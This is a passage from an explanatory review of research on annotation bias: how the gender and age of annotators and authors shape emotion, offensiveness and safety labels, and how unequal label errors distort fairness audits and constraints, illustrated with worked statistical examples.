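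Authors' labels are not perfect either. Li and colleagues could not justify 9.2% of them from the post, but kept them because only the author knows what they felt. For example, one person announced a new pet dove and labeled the post with love, excitement and optimism, which a reader could hardly have inferred from the text.

### Men's emotions in text

Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of label by gender in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*. They used 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where people share how they feel and tag each post with a mood such as "Lonely" or "Excited". The users had reported their gender. The researchers ran the posts through standard classifiers, dictionaries that score a text by its words, and nine language models small enough to run on their own computers.

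The tools sometimes labeled a negative post as positive or a positive post as negative. The classifiers and dictionaries made this error significantly more often on men's posts in all 18 combinations of tool and sentiment and in 115 of 144 combinations of tool and mood tag, and never significantly more often on women's posts. The language models showed the same pattern. The significance tests treat all posts as independent, although the average user wrote about 12 of them, so the consistency across tools is better evidence than the p-values.

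Smirnov and colleagues also calculated how far the errors could distort a comparison between groups. If a tool misses a share e of women's emotions and e + Δ of men's, and both groups express the emotion equally often, it will appear more common among women by

k = (1 − e) / (1 − e − Δ) − 1

With e = 30% and Δ = 5%, k is 7.7%. The actual value of k exceeded 10% in 48% of the combinations of tool and mood tag. It averaged 24% for "Excited" and only 4% for "Annoyed". These figures compare a group of only women with a group of only men. The distortion would be much smaller in a typical study, which compares mixed groups. With the same e and Δ, k would fall from 7.7% to about 1.5% if one group were 60% women and the other 40%.

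The researchers used enISEAR to see whether people make the same errors. Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2019) built this dataset, described in *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English*, by asking people in Britain and Ireland to write about an event in which they had felt a given emotion. They removed the emotion word and had five other people choose the emotion from a list of seven. Men wrote 423 of the 1,001 texts and women wrote 578.

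The outside annotators chose the wrong emotion in 27.8% of their labels for men's texts and 23.6% for women's. With one majority label per text, the rates were 23.4% and 18.2%, a barely significant difference (p = 0.047). The mix of emotions does not explain this gap. Shame and disgust were the hardest to recognise, and women wrote slightly more than their share of those texts. Based on the mix alone, the expected error rate for women's texts would be about one point higher than for men's.

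### Why men's texts get worse labels

Smirnov and colleagues suspected that annotators misread men, and that classifiers then learn from the wrong labels. The enISEAR result fits this explanation, but the dictionary results suggest it is incomplete. Dictionaries look up words and do not learn from labelled posts, yet they also made more errors for men. Men may write about their feelings less explicitly, so part of the difference could come from their posts being harder to classify. Men may also choose mood tags that match their posts less closely, in which case some of the "errors" are in the tags.

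The annotators of enISEAR did not know who had written each text, so gender stereotypes could influence them only through clues in the text. Annotators of faces, by contrast, could see the person.

In an experiment with 500 annotators and 250 texts, Weber, Greschner and Klinger (2026) found in *Less Is More?* that telling annotators the demographics of a text's author did not bring their labels closer to the correct emotion, except when it was unclear whether the emotion was positive or negative. Annotators labelled emotions more accurately when the correct emotion fitted a gender stereotype.

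Models that label speech may have a similar bias. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) compares models' ratings of how agitated speakers in parliament sounded with the average ratings given by people. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated men 0.061 lower than the human average and women 0.030 lower. The human ratings are other people's impressions, not measures of what the speakers felt.

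### What this means for benchmarks

Most emotion benchmarks treat outside annotators' labels as correct. A classifier that always gave the majority label of enISEAR's annotators would score 100% for both genders on a benchmark with those labels, but it would name the author's emotion in only 76.6% of men's texts and 81.8% of women's. A better classifier that recognised the emotions the annotators had missed would score lower.

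Errors may be more common in real posts than in enISEAR, because people wrote the enISEAR texts on request. *Donate or Create?* (Bagdon, Combs and colleagues, 2025) compared social-media posts that people wrote for a study with posts they had already published. The posts written for the study were 26% longer than the published posts that participants chose to match a given emotion, and were more often about events that typically cause that emotion.

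Whether an outsider's label is wrong depends on what the model is for. A company that wants to know how a post comes across needs readers' impressions, but a service that looks for people in distress needs to know what the author feels, so outsiders' errors about those feelings matter.

### Age in text and speech

Neither Smirnov and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report how well outsiders recognise the emotions of younger and older authors. Li and colleagues recorded each author's age group but had too few posts to analyse age separately.

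*How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (2025) had 12 teenagers and 12 adults act out emotions in speech and measured how far software's reading was from the intended emotion. In Danish, the software read teenagers' sadness more accurately than adults' (an average distance of 0.285 against 0.372), but it read adults' anger and calm slightly more accurately.

In an older study of words about age, *Addressing Age-Related Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2018), Díaz, Johnson and colleagues took 121 sentences containing "old" from blogs by older people and replaced the word with "young". Across 15 sentiment tools, the "young" sentences were 66% more likely to be scored positive than the originals.

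They then trained their own classifier on over a million tweets, which a program had labelled positive or negative according to the emoticons in them. Replacing "old" with "young" made a sentence 13.6% more likely to be classed as positive. When they removed the 13,781 tweets containing either word from the training data, the figure fell to 1.2%. They concluded that the bias came from the labels of those tweets. However, the people who wrote the tweets chose the emoticons, so the labels may have been correct. If people often complain when they write "old", a classifier can learn to treat the word as negative even if every label is correct.

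## Whether the annotator's gender and age change the label

A 24-year-old man rates a Reddit comment 2 out of 5 for offensiveness, and a 66-year-old woman rates it 4. Both may be right, because these ratings record reactions, unlike boxes drawn around a cyclist in an image. If women and men, or younger and older people, react differently on average, the choice of annotators affects what the dataset records as offensive, and a model trained on it learns those annotators' views.

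### One label or every label

Most projects ask several people to label each item and publish only the majority answer or the average. Combining the answers cancels out many of the mistakes annotators make when they misread instructions or click at random. A single answer per item simplifies training and testing, and it suits moderation, where someone must eventually either remove a comment or leave it up. Publishing each person's answers along with their age and gender also makes annotators easier to identify.

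One objection to majority voting is that it removes opinions as well as mistakes. Suppose 30% of people find a comment offensive. A vote among five randomly chosen annotators will label it "offensive" 16% of the time, and a vote among 11 will do so only 8% of the time. Hiring more annotators makes the label more stable but makes the minority's view less likely to appear in the dataset.

Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well majority labels represent the people who voted by calculating each annotator's agreement with the majority, corrected for chance. For the emotion "disgust", 27 of 82 annotators scored below 0.3. Agreement was also very low for more than 450 of the 1,481 annotators of a sentiment dataset that Díaz and colleagues had collected to study words about age. These scores are probably too high,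 because each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority and the sentiment texts had only about four votes each.

Low agreement can mean an unusual opinion or careless work, so Prabhakaran and colleagues also compared groups in the sentiment data. White annotators agreed with the majority slightly more than Black annotators did (0.42 against 0.37), but women and men did not differ significantly. Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that dataset makers publish every annotator's label and, where they can do so responsibly, the annotators' backgrounds. Publishing every label preserves individual opinions, which can't be recovered from a majority label, and still lets users take a majority vote.

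Few datasets allow comparisons of labels by annotator gender or age. For *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks* (2022), Biester, Sharma and colleagues asked the makers of 23 language datasets about their annotators. Sixteen replied, and most had not collected demographic information.

### Studies that found differences

Pei and Jurgens built the POPQUORN dataset to fill this gap and described it in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023). They collected 45,000 labels from a sample of 1,484 people that matched the US population by sex, age and race. One group rated how offensive 1,500 Reddit comments were on a scale from 1 to 5, and a second rated the politeness of work emails on the same scale. A third group answered questions about a passage by highlighting words in it, and the researchers scored these answers from 0 to 1 against a reference. A fourth group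 rewrote emails to make them politer.

The table shows estimated differences between groups, after adjusting for the item and the annotators' other traits. It compares women with men, and each age group with people aged 18 to 24. "ns" means not statistically significant.

| Group | Offensiveness | Politeness | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.02 (ns) | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| 25–29 | −0.19 | +0.29 | +0.01 (ns) |
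| 50–54 | −0.14 | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| 60–64 | +0.31 | +0.25 | 0.00 (ns) |
| Over 65 | +0.12 | +0.21 | +0.01 (ns) |

Women and men barely differed on any task. Age seemed to matter more. People over 60 found the comments more offensive than most younger groups did, and Pei and Jurgens suggest that older people may be less used to the language of Reddit. The youngest annotators gave emails the lowest politeness ratings. Pei and Jurgens regard differences on subjective tasks as valid views rather than mistakes, but that argument does not apply to question answering, where a lower score means a worse answer.

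Gender mattered more in DIVE, a set of safety ratings of AI-generated images that Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) describe in *Whose View of Safety?* They recruited 637 raters in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnic groups. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, together with the prompts that produced them, on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful).

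| Question | Men | Women | 18–27 | 28–43 | 44 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How harmful do you find this? | 0.85 | 1.08 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| How harmful would others find it? | 1.24 | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.27 |

The gap between women and men is 0.23 points for harm to oneself and 0.09 for harm to others. For harm to oneself, the probability that a woman's rating was higher than a man's was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. To measure the effect on a safety test, Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings per image from women and five from men, and flagged an image if the average exceeded a threshold. In each of three categories (sexually explicit, violent and biased images), women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men did, or roughly 3% to 4% of the whole set.

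Two features of DIVE probably enlarge the gender gap. Rastogi and colleagues preferred images on which trained safety raters had disagreed, and the prompts mention women and girls nearly twice as often as men and boys. The lack of an age difference in DIVE is also not conclusive, because the oldest age band starts at 44 and would hide any difference that begins at 60, as the one in POPQUORN appeared to.

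*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) presents a third dataset, which compares ratings from people who belong to the group a text is about with ratings from people who do not. It has 6,822 computer-written posts about eight groups, including women. The posts come with or without an invented conversation around them. Three members of the group and three non-members rated how toxic each post would be to that group. Members and non-members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts.

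That figure should be compared with a baseline, because two panels from the same population would also disagree. If each person has a 30% chance of calling a post toxic, the majority labels of two random panels of three will differ 34% of the time. The direction of the disagreement is more informative. Non-members rated posts about women, Black people and LGBTQ+ people as more toxic than members did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic.

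In ModelCitizens, the non-members who labeled posts about women were mostly men, and they saw more harm than women did, the opposite of DIVE. The questions probably explain the difference. DIVE asked people about their own reaction, while ModelCitizens asked men to guess how women would react. Men may overestimate women's reactions or prefer to err on the side of caution.

Suvarna and colleagues conclude that the gold standard for detecting toxic language should be the labels given by members of the group a post is about. Each post would still have one label. This suits the question they asked, since women know better than men what is hurtful to women. But women also disagree with one another, and a majority of them can still outvote the rest. None of the eight groups is defined by age, so the dataset cannot show whether older people judge posts about old age differently.

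### Studies that found few differences

Biester and colleagues looked for gender differences in four existing datasets. Annotators had rated the emotions in news headlines, the similarity of word pairs, the sentiment of short texts about age, and how sure a writer was that a statement was true.

The researchers used a permutation test. They measured how far women's and men's ratings differed, then shuffled the annotators into two random groups up to 10,000 times and counted how often the random groups differed more than the real ones. If that rarely happens, chance is an unlikely explanation for the real difference.

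| Task | Men | Women | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in headlines (7 scales) | 3 | 3 | 0.28 to 0.61 |
| Word pairs, similarity | 196 | 157 | 0.053 |
| Word pairs, relatedness | 196 | 157 | 0.79 |
| Sentiment | 736 | 744 | 0.021 |
| Writer's certainty | 282 | 211 | 0.76 |

Only sentiment labels differed significantly between men and women. Men more often chose "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative", while women more often chose "neutral" or one of the extremes. Even this result is weaker than its p-value suggests, because Biester and colleagues chose which difference to test after looking at charts of the data.

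In the charts for the headlines, men seemed to answer "no emotion" more often than women, but one or two unusual annotators could account for the whole pattern. The test was also unlikely to confirm even a real difference, because there are only ten ways to split six people into two groups of three.

Biester and colleagues also found that neither women nor men agreed significantly more with annotators of their own gender than with those of the other. They point out that their tasks have less to do with identity than hate speech does, so their results do not contradict those from DIVE.

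In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) studied harmful language by reanalysing the offensiveness ratings in POPQUORN and three other datasets. Their statistical model included the annotators' traits, hundreds of features of the texts, and combinations of the two. In POPQUORN and in Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social-media comments, no annotator trait had a direct effect distinguishable from zero. This includes age, although Pei and Jurgens had found several significant age differences in the same POPQUORN ratings.

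### Why fifty labels are not fifty opinions

The two analyses of POPQUORN reach different results mainly because they treat several labels from the same person differently. Some people are strict and give high ratings to almost everything, and others are lenient. If a strict person rates 50 comments, the dataset gains about 50 high ratings that all come from one person.

An invented example shows the effect. Three women and three men each rate the same 50 comments. Their personal averages are:

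| | First | Second | Third | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Men | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The gap between women's and men's average ratings is 0.4. Suppose each person's ratings vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst who treats the data as 150 independent ratings by women and 150 by men gets a standard error of about 0.12 for the gap. The gap is more than three times the standard error, so the p-value is below 0.001.

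If each person counts as one observation, the comparison has three women and three men. Their individual averages vary so much within each group that the standard error of the gap is 0.23, and the p-value is 0.16. A permutation test gives a similar result, since 4 of the 20 ways to choose three of the six people produce a gap of at least 0.4. The data are therefore quite compatible with no difference between women and men in general. Asking each person to rate 500 comments would not help, because there would still be only six people.

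A multilevel regression solves this by giving each annotator a separate term:

rating = baseline + group effect + annotator's own strictness + item's own offensiveness + remaining error

Pei and Jurgens's model had a term for the item but none for the annotator. Maurer and colleagues ran a nearly identical model on the offensiveness ratings with and without an annotator term. The table shows some of their results.

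| Comparison | Estimated difference | Standard error without annotator term | Standard error with it | p-value with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | −0.01 | 0.020 | 0.072 | 0.84 |
| Ages 25–29 and over 65 | −0.30 | 0.045 | 0.159 | 0.06 |
| Ages 60–64 and over 65 | +0.19 | 0.051 | 0.180 | 0.29 |

The estimates hardly changed, but the standard errors became about 3.5 times as large, and no difference remained statistically significant. For comparing groups of annotators, the 13,036 ratings provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

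The best estimate is that people in their late twenties rate comments 0.3 points lower than people over 65, but the study has too few annotators to confirm or exclude this difference. The result for gender is more informative because the 95% range for the difference between women and men, about −0.16 to +0.13, makes a gap as large as the 0.23 in DIVE unlikely for these comments.

The same mistake probably doesn't explain the gap in DIVE, which had about 320 raters of each gender. Even if raters' personal averages had a standard deviation of 0.8 (it was about 0.6 in POPQUORN), the gap would be 3.6 times its standard error. More likely, women and men react differently to sexual or violent images but similarly to the average rude comment on Reddit.

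Maurer and colleagues did not rerun the politeness task, in which annotators also rated 50 emails each. If its standard errors are too small by the same factor, the gender difference could easily be due to chance. The age difference might remain statistically significant, since a gap of 0.3 would still be more than 2.5 times its standard error. But every age comparison uses the same youngest group, so a few unusually strict annotators in that group could have produced the whole pattern.

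### Effects that depend on the text

A group difference can be absent on average and still appear for certain texts or people. Maurer and colleagues found several such cases. In POPQUORN, annotators gave higher ratings to comments with more hateful words, but this effect was small among the youngest annotators and grew with age. In Measuring Hate Speech, older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. If the two effects were equally large, they would cancel out in an analysis of age alone.

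In the third dataset, D3CODE, 4,309 people from several countries rated 4,402 online comments. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the annotators in half and analysed each half separately. Only the importance people placed on protecting others from harm had a direct effect in both halves. Women appeared to give higher ratings to comments with slurs about prostitution. Only about half of the effects appeared in both halves, even though the halves had a similar make-up and rated the same comments. A finding from one pool of annotators may not hold for another.

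The last dataset, CTDP, contains comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. Across three samples from it, the only factors that directly affected the toxicity rating every time were whether annotators were happy to see the comment and whether they thought the site should remove it. These answers predict the rating well but hardly explain it, since someone who wants a comment removed will usually also call it toxic.

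The finding about older people and hateful words has two weaknesses. Maurer and colleagues searched 455 possible effects in POPQUORN and found seven that stood out. Their method shrinks weak effects towards zero, which reduces false alarms but does not rule them out. Their model also lets annotators differ in overall strictness but not in how strongly they react to hateful words. If a few of the older annotators happen to be very sensitive to slurs, the model will therefore treat their many ratings as strong evidence about older people in general.

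Because of such effects, they suggest having many women of different backgrounds label comments that contain slurs against women. Other comments may need fewer annotators.

### Can traits predict a person's labels?

If annotators' backgrounds affect their labels, a model given those backgrounds should predict each person's labels better. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, tested this on Measuring Hate Speech and CTDP with a model given each annotator's age, gender, education, politics and several other traits. On the hate-speech data, it predicted individual labels with an F1 score of 0.725, while a model trained only on the text and majority labels scored 0.415. They dispute earlier work by Orlikowski and colleagues, who found no benefit from adding one trait at a time.

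The size of the improvement depends heavily on the software that converts the text into numbers. With two other common programs, the text-only model scored 0.698 and 0.702 on hate speech, and the model with traits scored 0.708 and 0.710. On the toxicity data, the traits added 0.03 to 0.04. Nearly all the annotators in the hate-speech test had also labelled texts in the training data, and a combination of eight or nine traits can come close to identifying one person, so the model may have learned individuals' habits rather than the views of groups. A test on new annotators would show which of the two it had learned.

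Zhang and Çöltekin also examined which traits the model grouped together. Among an annotator's 50 nearest neighbours in the model's internal representation, people of the same age group were 2.0 times as common as expected by chance on the hate-speech data and 2.7 times on the toxicity data. For gender, the figure was about 1.7 on both. The age and gender figures are not directly comparable, because about half of an annotator's neighbours would share their gender by chance, so the gender figure cannot go much above 2. Gender reaches 65% of the greatest possible increase over chance on both datasets, while age reaches 30% on the hate-speech data and 57% on the toxicity data. Neither measure is strong evidence about labelling, because the model calculates each person's position from their traits, which already places similar people close together.

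*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) presents a model whose parts can specialise in different groups of annotators. The model did best on datasets with a lot of disagreement. Its input also identified which annotator had given each rating, so we can't tell from its success how much the demographic information contributed.

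### Faces and boxes

When annotators label photographs of people, their own traits and the subject's can jointly affect the label. For *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) collected portraits of 56 people who had reported their sex and ethnicity. They then showed 14 portraits to each of 49 women and 49 men, who estimated each subject's income and rated the subject's warmth, competence, status and competitiveness.

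The subject's sex affected all five ratings. On its own, the annotator's sex affected only the competence rating, and that result was barely significant (p = 0.04). The competitiveness rating depended on the combination of the annotator's and the subject's sex (p = 0.004). Haliburton and colleagues ran 40 such tests, so one or two results below 0.05 would be unsurprising even if the annotator's sex had no influence. The effect of the subject's sex is much more consistent. Like the bias towards calling women's smiles "happy" in emotion datasets, it would persist in a team with equal numbers of women and men, because both share the stereotype.

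Haliburton and colleagues also had 105 women and 105 men draw boxes around vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in ten street photographs, and compared the boxes with those in the original dataset. Women and men were about equally accurate (p = 0.36 for overlap with the original boxes). Accuracy did vary with the annotators' ethnicity, but Haliburton and colleagues warn against generalising this to other tasks. In both experiments, they counted each annotator once when comparing women with men, so repeated labels are not a problem. They did not compare age groups.

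### Language models as annotators

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text because models are cheaper than human annotators and spare people from reading abuse, but a model's labels may be closer to the views of some groups than others. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash on two datasets of toxic comments and on POPQUORN's offensiveness and politeness ratings. They used three prompts and compared each of the 75,223 resulting labels with those of individual annotators.

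No group agreed with the models most on every dataset. On one toxicity dataset, the models agreed less with men than with other annotators, and on the other, made up of Wikipedia comments, they agreed more with men. On POPQUORN's offensiveness ratings, only GPT-4o mini showed a significant difference, agreeing less with men. The differences were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. In both toxicity datasets, the models agreed more with the gender that made up more of the annotators, but two datasets are too few to show a pattern.

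Disagreement among annotators predicted a model's agreement with them far better than gender, race or education did. This is partly because a model can match only one person if five people give five different ratings. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern when language models label text. That holds for the traits they tested, but they did not examine age, even though POPQUORN records it. All three models are also several generations old.

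Suvarna and colleagues found a larger problem when they tested existing tools for detecting toxic language against members' labels. The tools, which included OpenAI's moderation system, matched those labels for an average of only 63.6% of posts.

One possible remedy is to tell the model whose view to take. Rastogi and colleagues asked a small version of Google's Gemma model to rate the DIVE images, with and without a description of the rater's gender, age and ethnicity. They measured how similarly the model and people ranked the images, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Adding the description raised the score from 0.02 to 0.24 for women and 0.22 for men, and to 0.25 for the youngest raters and 0.22 for the oldest.

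The improvement is large, but it started from almost nothing, and its cause is unclear. A score of 0.02 means that the model's ratings were nearly unrelated to anyone's, so the description may only have led it to take the task more literally or use the scale differently. A simple check would be to give the model the wrong group's description. If the score were the same as with the right one, the model would not be representing women's or older people's views at all. Xu and colleagues had a language model rate texts in the role of different annotators and found that its ratings matched people's moderately well.

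## How unequal label errors make models unfair and hide it

Wrong training labels can teach a model to make mistakes about a group. Chen and Joo's classifier, for example, learned to label women happy more often than men. Errors in the test labels don't change the model, but they distort measurements of how well it works for the group. In the MAMA-MIA breast scans, automatic test outlines made one model's performance gap between age groups look 40% larger. The two problems usually occur together because training and test data tend to be random parts of the same dataset.

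### How wrong test labels create a gap

Suppose a model screens a group of people for a disease that a share π of them have. The model flags a share t of the ill people (its detection rate) and a share f of the healthy people (its false-alarm rate). The labels wrongly mark a share a of the ill people as healthy and a share b of the healthy people as ill.

A tester who trusts the labels counts how many of the people labelled "ill" the model flags. Those people include the correctly labelled ill, who make up π(1 − a) of the group, and some healthy people, who make up (1 − π)b. If the model's errors are independent of the label errors, it flags a share t of these ill people and a share f of these healthy people. The tester therefore gets

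measured detection rate = [π(1 − a)t + (1 − π)bf] / [π(1 − a) + (1 − π)b]

Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 30% of each group is ill. A model detects 90% of ill people and raises a false alarm for 10% of healthy people, whatever their sex. Annotators overlook 5% of the ill in both groups, but they label 2% of healthy men and 10% of healthy women "ill". As a result, 299 men have the label "ill" (285 ill and 14 healthy), and the model flags about 258 of them, or 86%. Among the women, 355 have the label (285 ill and 70 healthy), and the model flags about 264 of them, or 74%. An auditor using these labels would report a 12-point gap in detection rate, although the model performs equally well for both groups.

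The formula is easier to interpret when rewritten with the positive predictive value (PPV) of the label "ill", which is 95% for the men and 80% for the women:

measured detection rate = PPV × t + (1 − PPV) × f

If annotators never label healthy people "ill", the PPV is 100% and the measured detection rate equals the true one, however many ill people they overlook. The PPV also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose annotators make both kinds of error 5% of the time in every group, but 30% of older people and 10% of younger people are ill. The measured detection rate is then 81% for older people and 64% for younger people. A model can therefore seem to work worse for a mostly healthy group even if its error rates and the annotators' are the same in every group.

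### When the model repeats the labels' errors

Independence is a reasonable assumption when label errors are random, but not when they follow a pattern the model can learn, such as annotators mistaking a harmless scar for disease. The table compares the model above with one that has learned the pattern and flags 90% of the healthy people whom annotators labelled "ill".

| Model and group | Measured detection | Measured false alarms | True detection | True false alarms |
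|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, men | 86% | 12% | 90% | 10% |
| Independent errors, women | 74% | 12% | 90% | 10% |
| Copied errors, men | 90% | 12% | 90% | 12% |
| Copied errors, women | 90% | 12% | 90% | 18% |

The fair model fails the audit, while the model that copies the label errors passes with identical scores for men and women, even though it raises more false alarms for healthy women.

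A model can also copy annotators' oversights. If 300 women are ill and annotators overlook 60 of them, a model that misses the same 60 but finds 216 of the other 240 has a detection rate of 90% when measured against the labels, but a true rate of 72%.

A tester who doesn't assume independence can still calculate limits on the true rate. In this example, it lies between 72%, if the model flags none of the 60 overlooked women, and 92%, if it flags all of them. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) derives such limits for tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The labels for these tools record arrests, so defendants who reoffend without being arrested are labeled as not reoffending.

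Researchers reanalysed COMPAS, a commercial tool that, according to the news organisation ProPublica, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. They assumed that 12% of the white defendants had reoffended without being arrested, enough to make the two groups' reoffending rates equal. Under most scenarios for how COMPAS had scored these people, the gaps in its error rates between the groups were larger than those measured.

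### Equal error rates can still cause unequal harm

Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when label errors are equally common in every group. They took data from the US census, a bank and an online comment platform, treated the existing labels as correct, and flipped a random share of them. They compared the largest and smallest groups by sex or race, but not by age.

Their main measure was calibration error, the difference between how confident a model is and how often it is right. They sorted predictions into ten bands by confidence, calculated the difference in each band and averaged the results, giving more weight to bands with more predictions. If a band has 100 predictions with an average confidence of 0.8 and 70 are correct, its difference is 0.1.

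In one experiment, the model was left unchanged and up to 30% of the test labels were flipped. When the task was predicting people's income, flipping 10% changed the calibration error by at least 20%. In another experiment, training labels were flipped and the test labels were kept intact, and flipping 5% was enough to cause significant changes for the smaller groups. At the same rate of label errors, the percentage change was on average 1.5 times as large for the smallest group as for the largest. Large neural networks were less sensitive to wrong training labels than simpler models.

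For training data, a plausible reason is that a small group has too few correct examples left for the model to learn from. The explanation for test data is less convincing. Adebayo and colleagues argue that flipping even a few labels can have a dramatic effect in a small group, but random flipping changes about the same share of labels in every group. A small sample makes the result more variable, but not necessarily worse on average. They also report percentage changes, which would make a group with low initial calibration error appear more sensitive.

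They also tested three training methods designed to cope with wrong labels, using small photographs with an artificial minority of 30%. Calibration for the majority held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority suffered even at low rates of label error. A developer who checked only the overall result could conclude that the method had solved the problem.

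### Finding the labels that move a gap most

Adebayo and colleagues also developed a way to find the training labels that most affect how well a model serves a group. The direct approach would be to change one label, retrain the model, measure the group's calibration error and repeat this for every label. With 100,000 labels, that means training 100,000 models. They estimate the result from a single trained model instead:

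influence of label j ≈ −(∇G)ᵀ H⁻¹ (∇_y ∇_θ ℓ_j)

The rightmost term describes how a small change in label j alters that example's pull on the model's parameters θ. H⁻¹, the inverse of a matrix describing the curvature of the training error, converts this change into the shift in θ that retraining would produce. ∇G describes how the group's calibration error G responds to such a shift. Multiplying the three terms gives the estimated effect of the label change on G.

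To test the method, they flipped 10% to 30% of the training labels and checked how many of the 50 top-ranked labels were ones they had flipped. The share was 71% for census data, 69% for bank data and 82% for online comments. When they ranked examples by how badly the model fitted them, the share was only 11% to 21%. With confident learning, it was 15% to 25% on the census and bank data, about the same as picking at random.

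They then flipped 20% of the training labels, used the method to select the 20% most influential labels, reversed those and briefly continued training. Calibration improved for every group, and most for the smallest. They also claim to prove that this kind of relabelling cannot make calibration worse. However, the proof shows only that relabelling lowers an upper limit on the calibration error, and the error can rise even as that limit falls.

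The method depends on correct test labels. If the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels, the method may rank correct training labels as harmful because they disagree with the test labels. Adebayo and colleagues also applied it only to logistic regression, a simple model for which H is easy to calculate.

### When a fairness constraint repairs biased labels

If nobody can correct the labels, a developer might train the model under a fairness constraint, which requires some measure to be equal across groups. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that this can recover the model that correct labels would have produced.

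They assume that the best possible model misclassifies the same share η of people in each group and flags equal shares of both. They also assume that annotators label one group correctly but overlook a random share ν of the positive cases in the other. Suppose η is 10% and annotators overlook half of the ill women. Of the women the best model flags as ill, 90% are ill but only 45% are labeled ill, so a model trained to match the labels does best by classifying every woman as healthy.

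Equal opportunity requires the detection rate, measured with the recorded labels, to be the same for women and men. A model that calls every woman healthy has a detection rate of zero for women, so to meet this constraint it would also have to call every man healthy, which would produce many errors on the men's correct labels. The best model satisfies the constraint. Because annotators overlooked ill women at random, it detects the same share of the women labeled "ill" as of all ill women, so b is zero and the measured detection rate is the true one.

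The best model wins if the group with correct labels is large enough. With r as the share of people in the affected group, the condition is

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η] > 0

In the example, if a quarter of the people are women, the left side is 0.575, so the method works. If η is 20%, annotators overlook 90% of ill women and half of the people are women, the left side is −0.12, and the constrained model classifies everyone as healthy.

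Equalised odds, a stricter constraint that requires equal false-alarm rates as well as equal detection rates, does worse. If the best model flags half of each group, its measured false-alarm rate in the example is 10% for men but 37% for women, because it correctly flags most of the ill women whom annotators overlooked, and these count as false alarms. The constraint therefore rules out the best model.

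The assumption that both groups are equally often ill is a serious limitation for medical data. If the best model flags 50% of one group and 10% of the other, with η at 10% in both, it detects 90% of the ill people in the first group and 50% in the second. Equal opportunity would then exclude this model even if every label were correct. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the proof to any data distribution, but still assumes that the most accurate model is fair. Petersen and colleagues warn that when a task is truly harder for one group, forcing equal error rates lowers performance for the other.

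### When a constraint makes things worse

Blum and Stangl's proof also assumes that annotators miss positive cases but never label a negative case as positive. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) covers errors in both directions. In one of its theorems, two groups are identical except that one has correct labels and the other has random errors. If the model must have equal measured detection rates in both groups, it flags ill and healthy people equally often, which makes it useless.

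If the model applies one rule to everyone, its measured detection rate is t in the group with correct labels and PPV × t + (1 − PPV) × f in the other. Here t is the model's true detection rate, f is its false-positive rate, and PPV is the share of the other group's positive labels that are correct. The two measured rates can be equal only if t = f.

Wang and colleagues demonstrated the effect on Adult, a public census dataset used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They flipped 30% of the women's labels at random and left the men's correct labels unchanged. Requiring equal detection rates then lowered the model's accuracy more for men (from 80.4% to 73.0%) than for women (from 91.6% to 88.3%).

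A model can also appear fair when it is not. In an example by Wang and colleagues, a quarter of one group's labels are wrong. The constrained model has a measured detection rate of 50% in both groups, but its true rate is 67% in the group with wrong labels and 50% in the other.

They also give a general formula for the hidden gap, but it contradicts this example. For the group with wrong labels, it predicts a true detection rate of 42% instead of 67%. The formula assumes that a model's predictions depend on the truth only through the recorded label, so that label errors always make the model look better than it is. This assumption suits a model that copies its labels, but not random errors, which a model can partly overcome because it also learns from the images or other data. The example still supports their main point that equal measured rates can hide unequal true ones.

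### Correcting the training instead of the labels

Wang and colleagues propose changing the penalties for errors during training. If annotators label 20% of ill women as healthy and make no other mistakes, the penalty for a woman labelled "ill" becomes 1.25 times the usual penalty for missing an ill person, minus 0.25 times the usual penalty for flagging a healthy one. Averaged over all ill women, including those labelled "healthy", this equals the penalty with correct labels.

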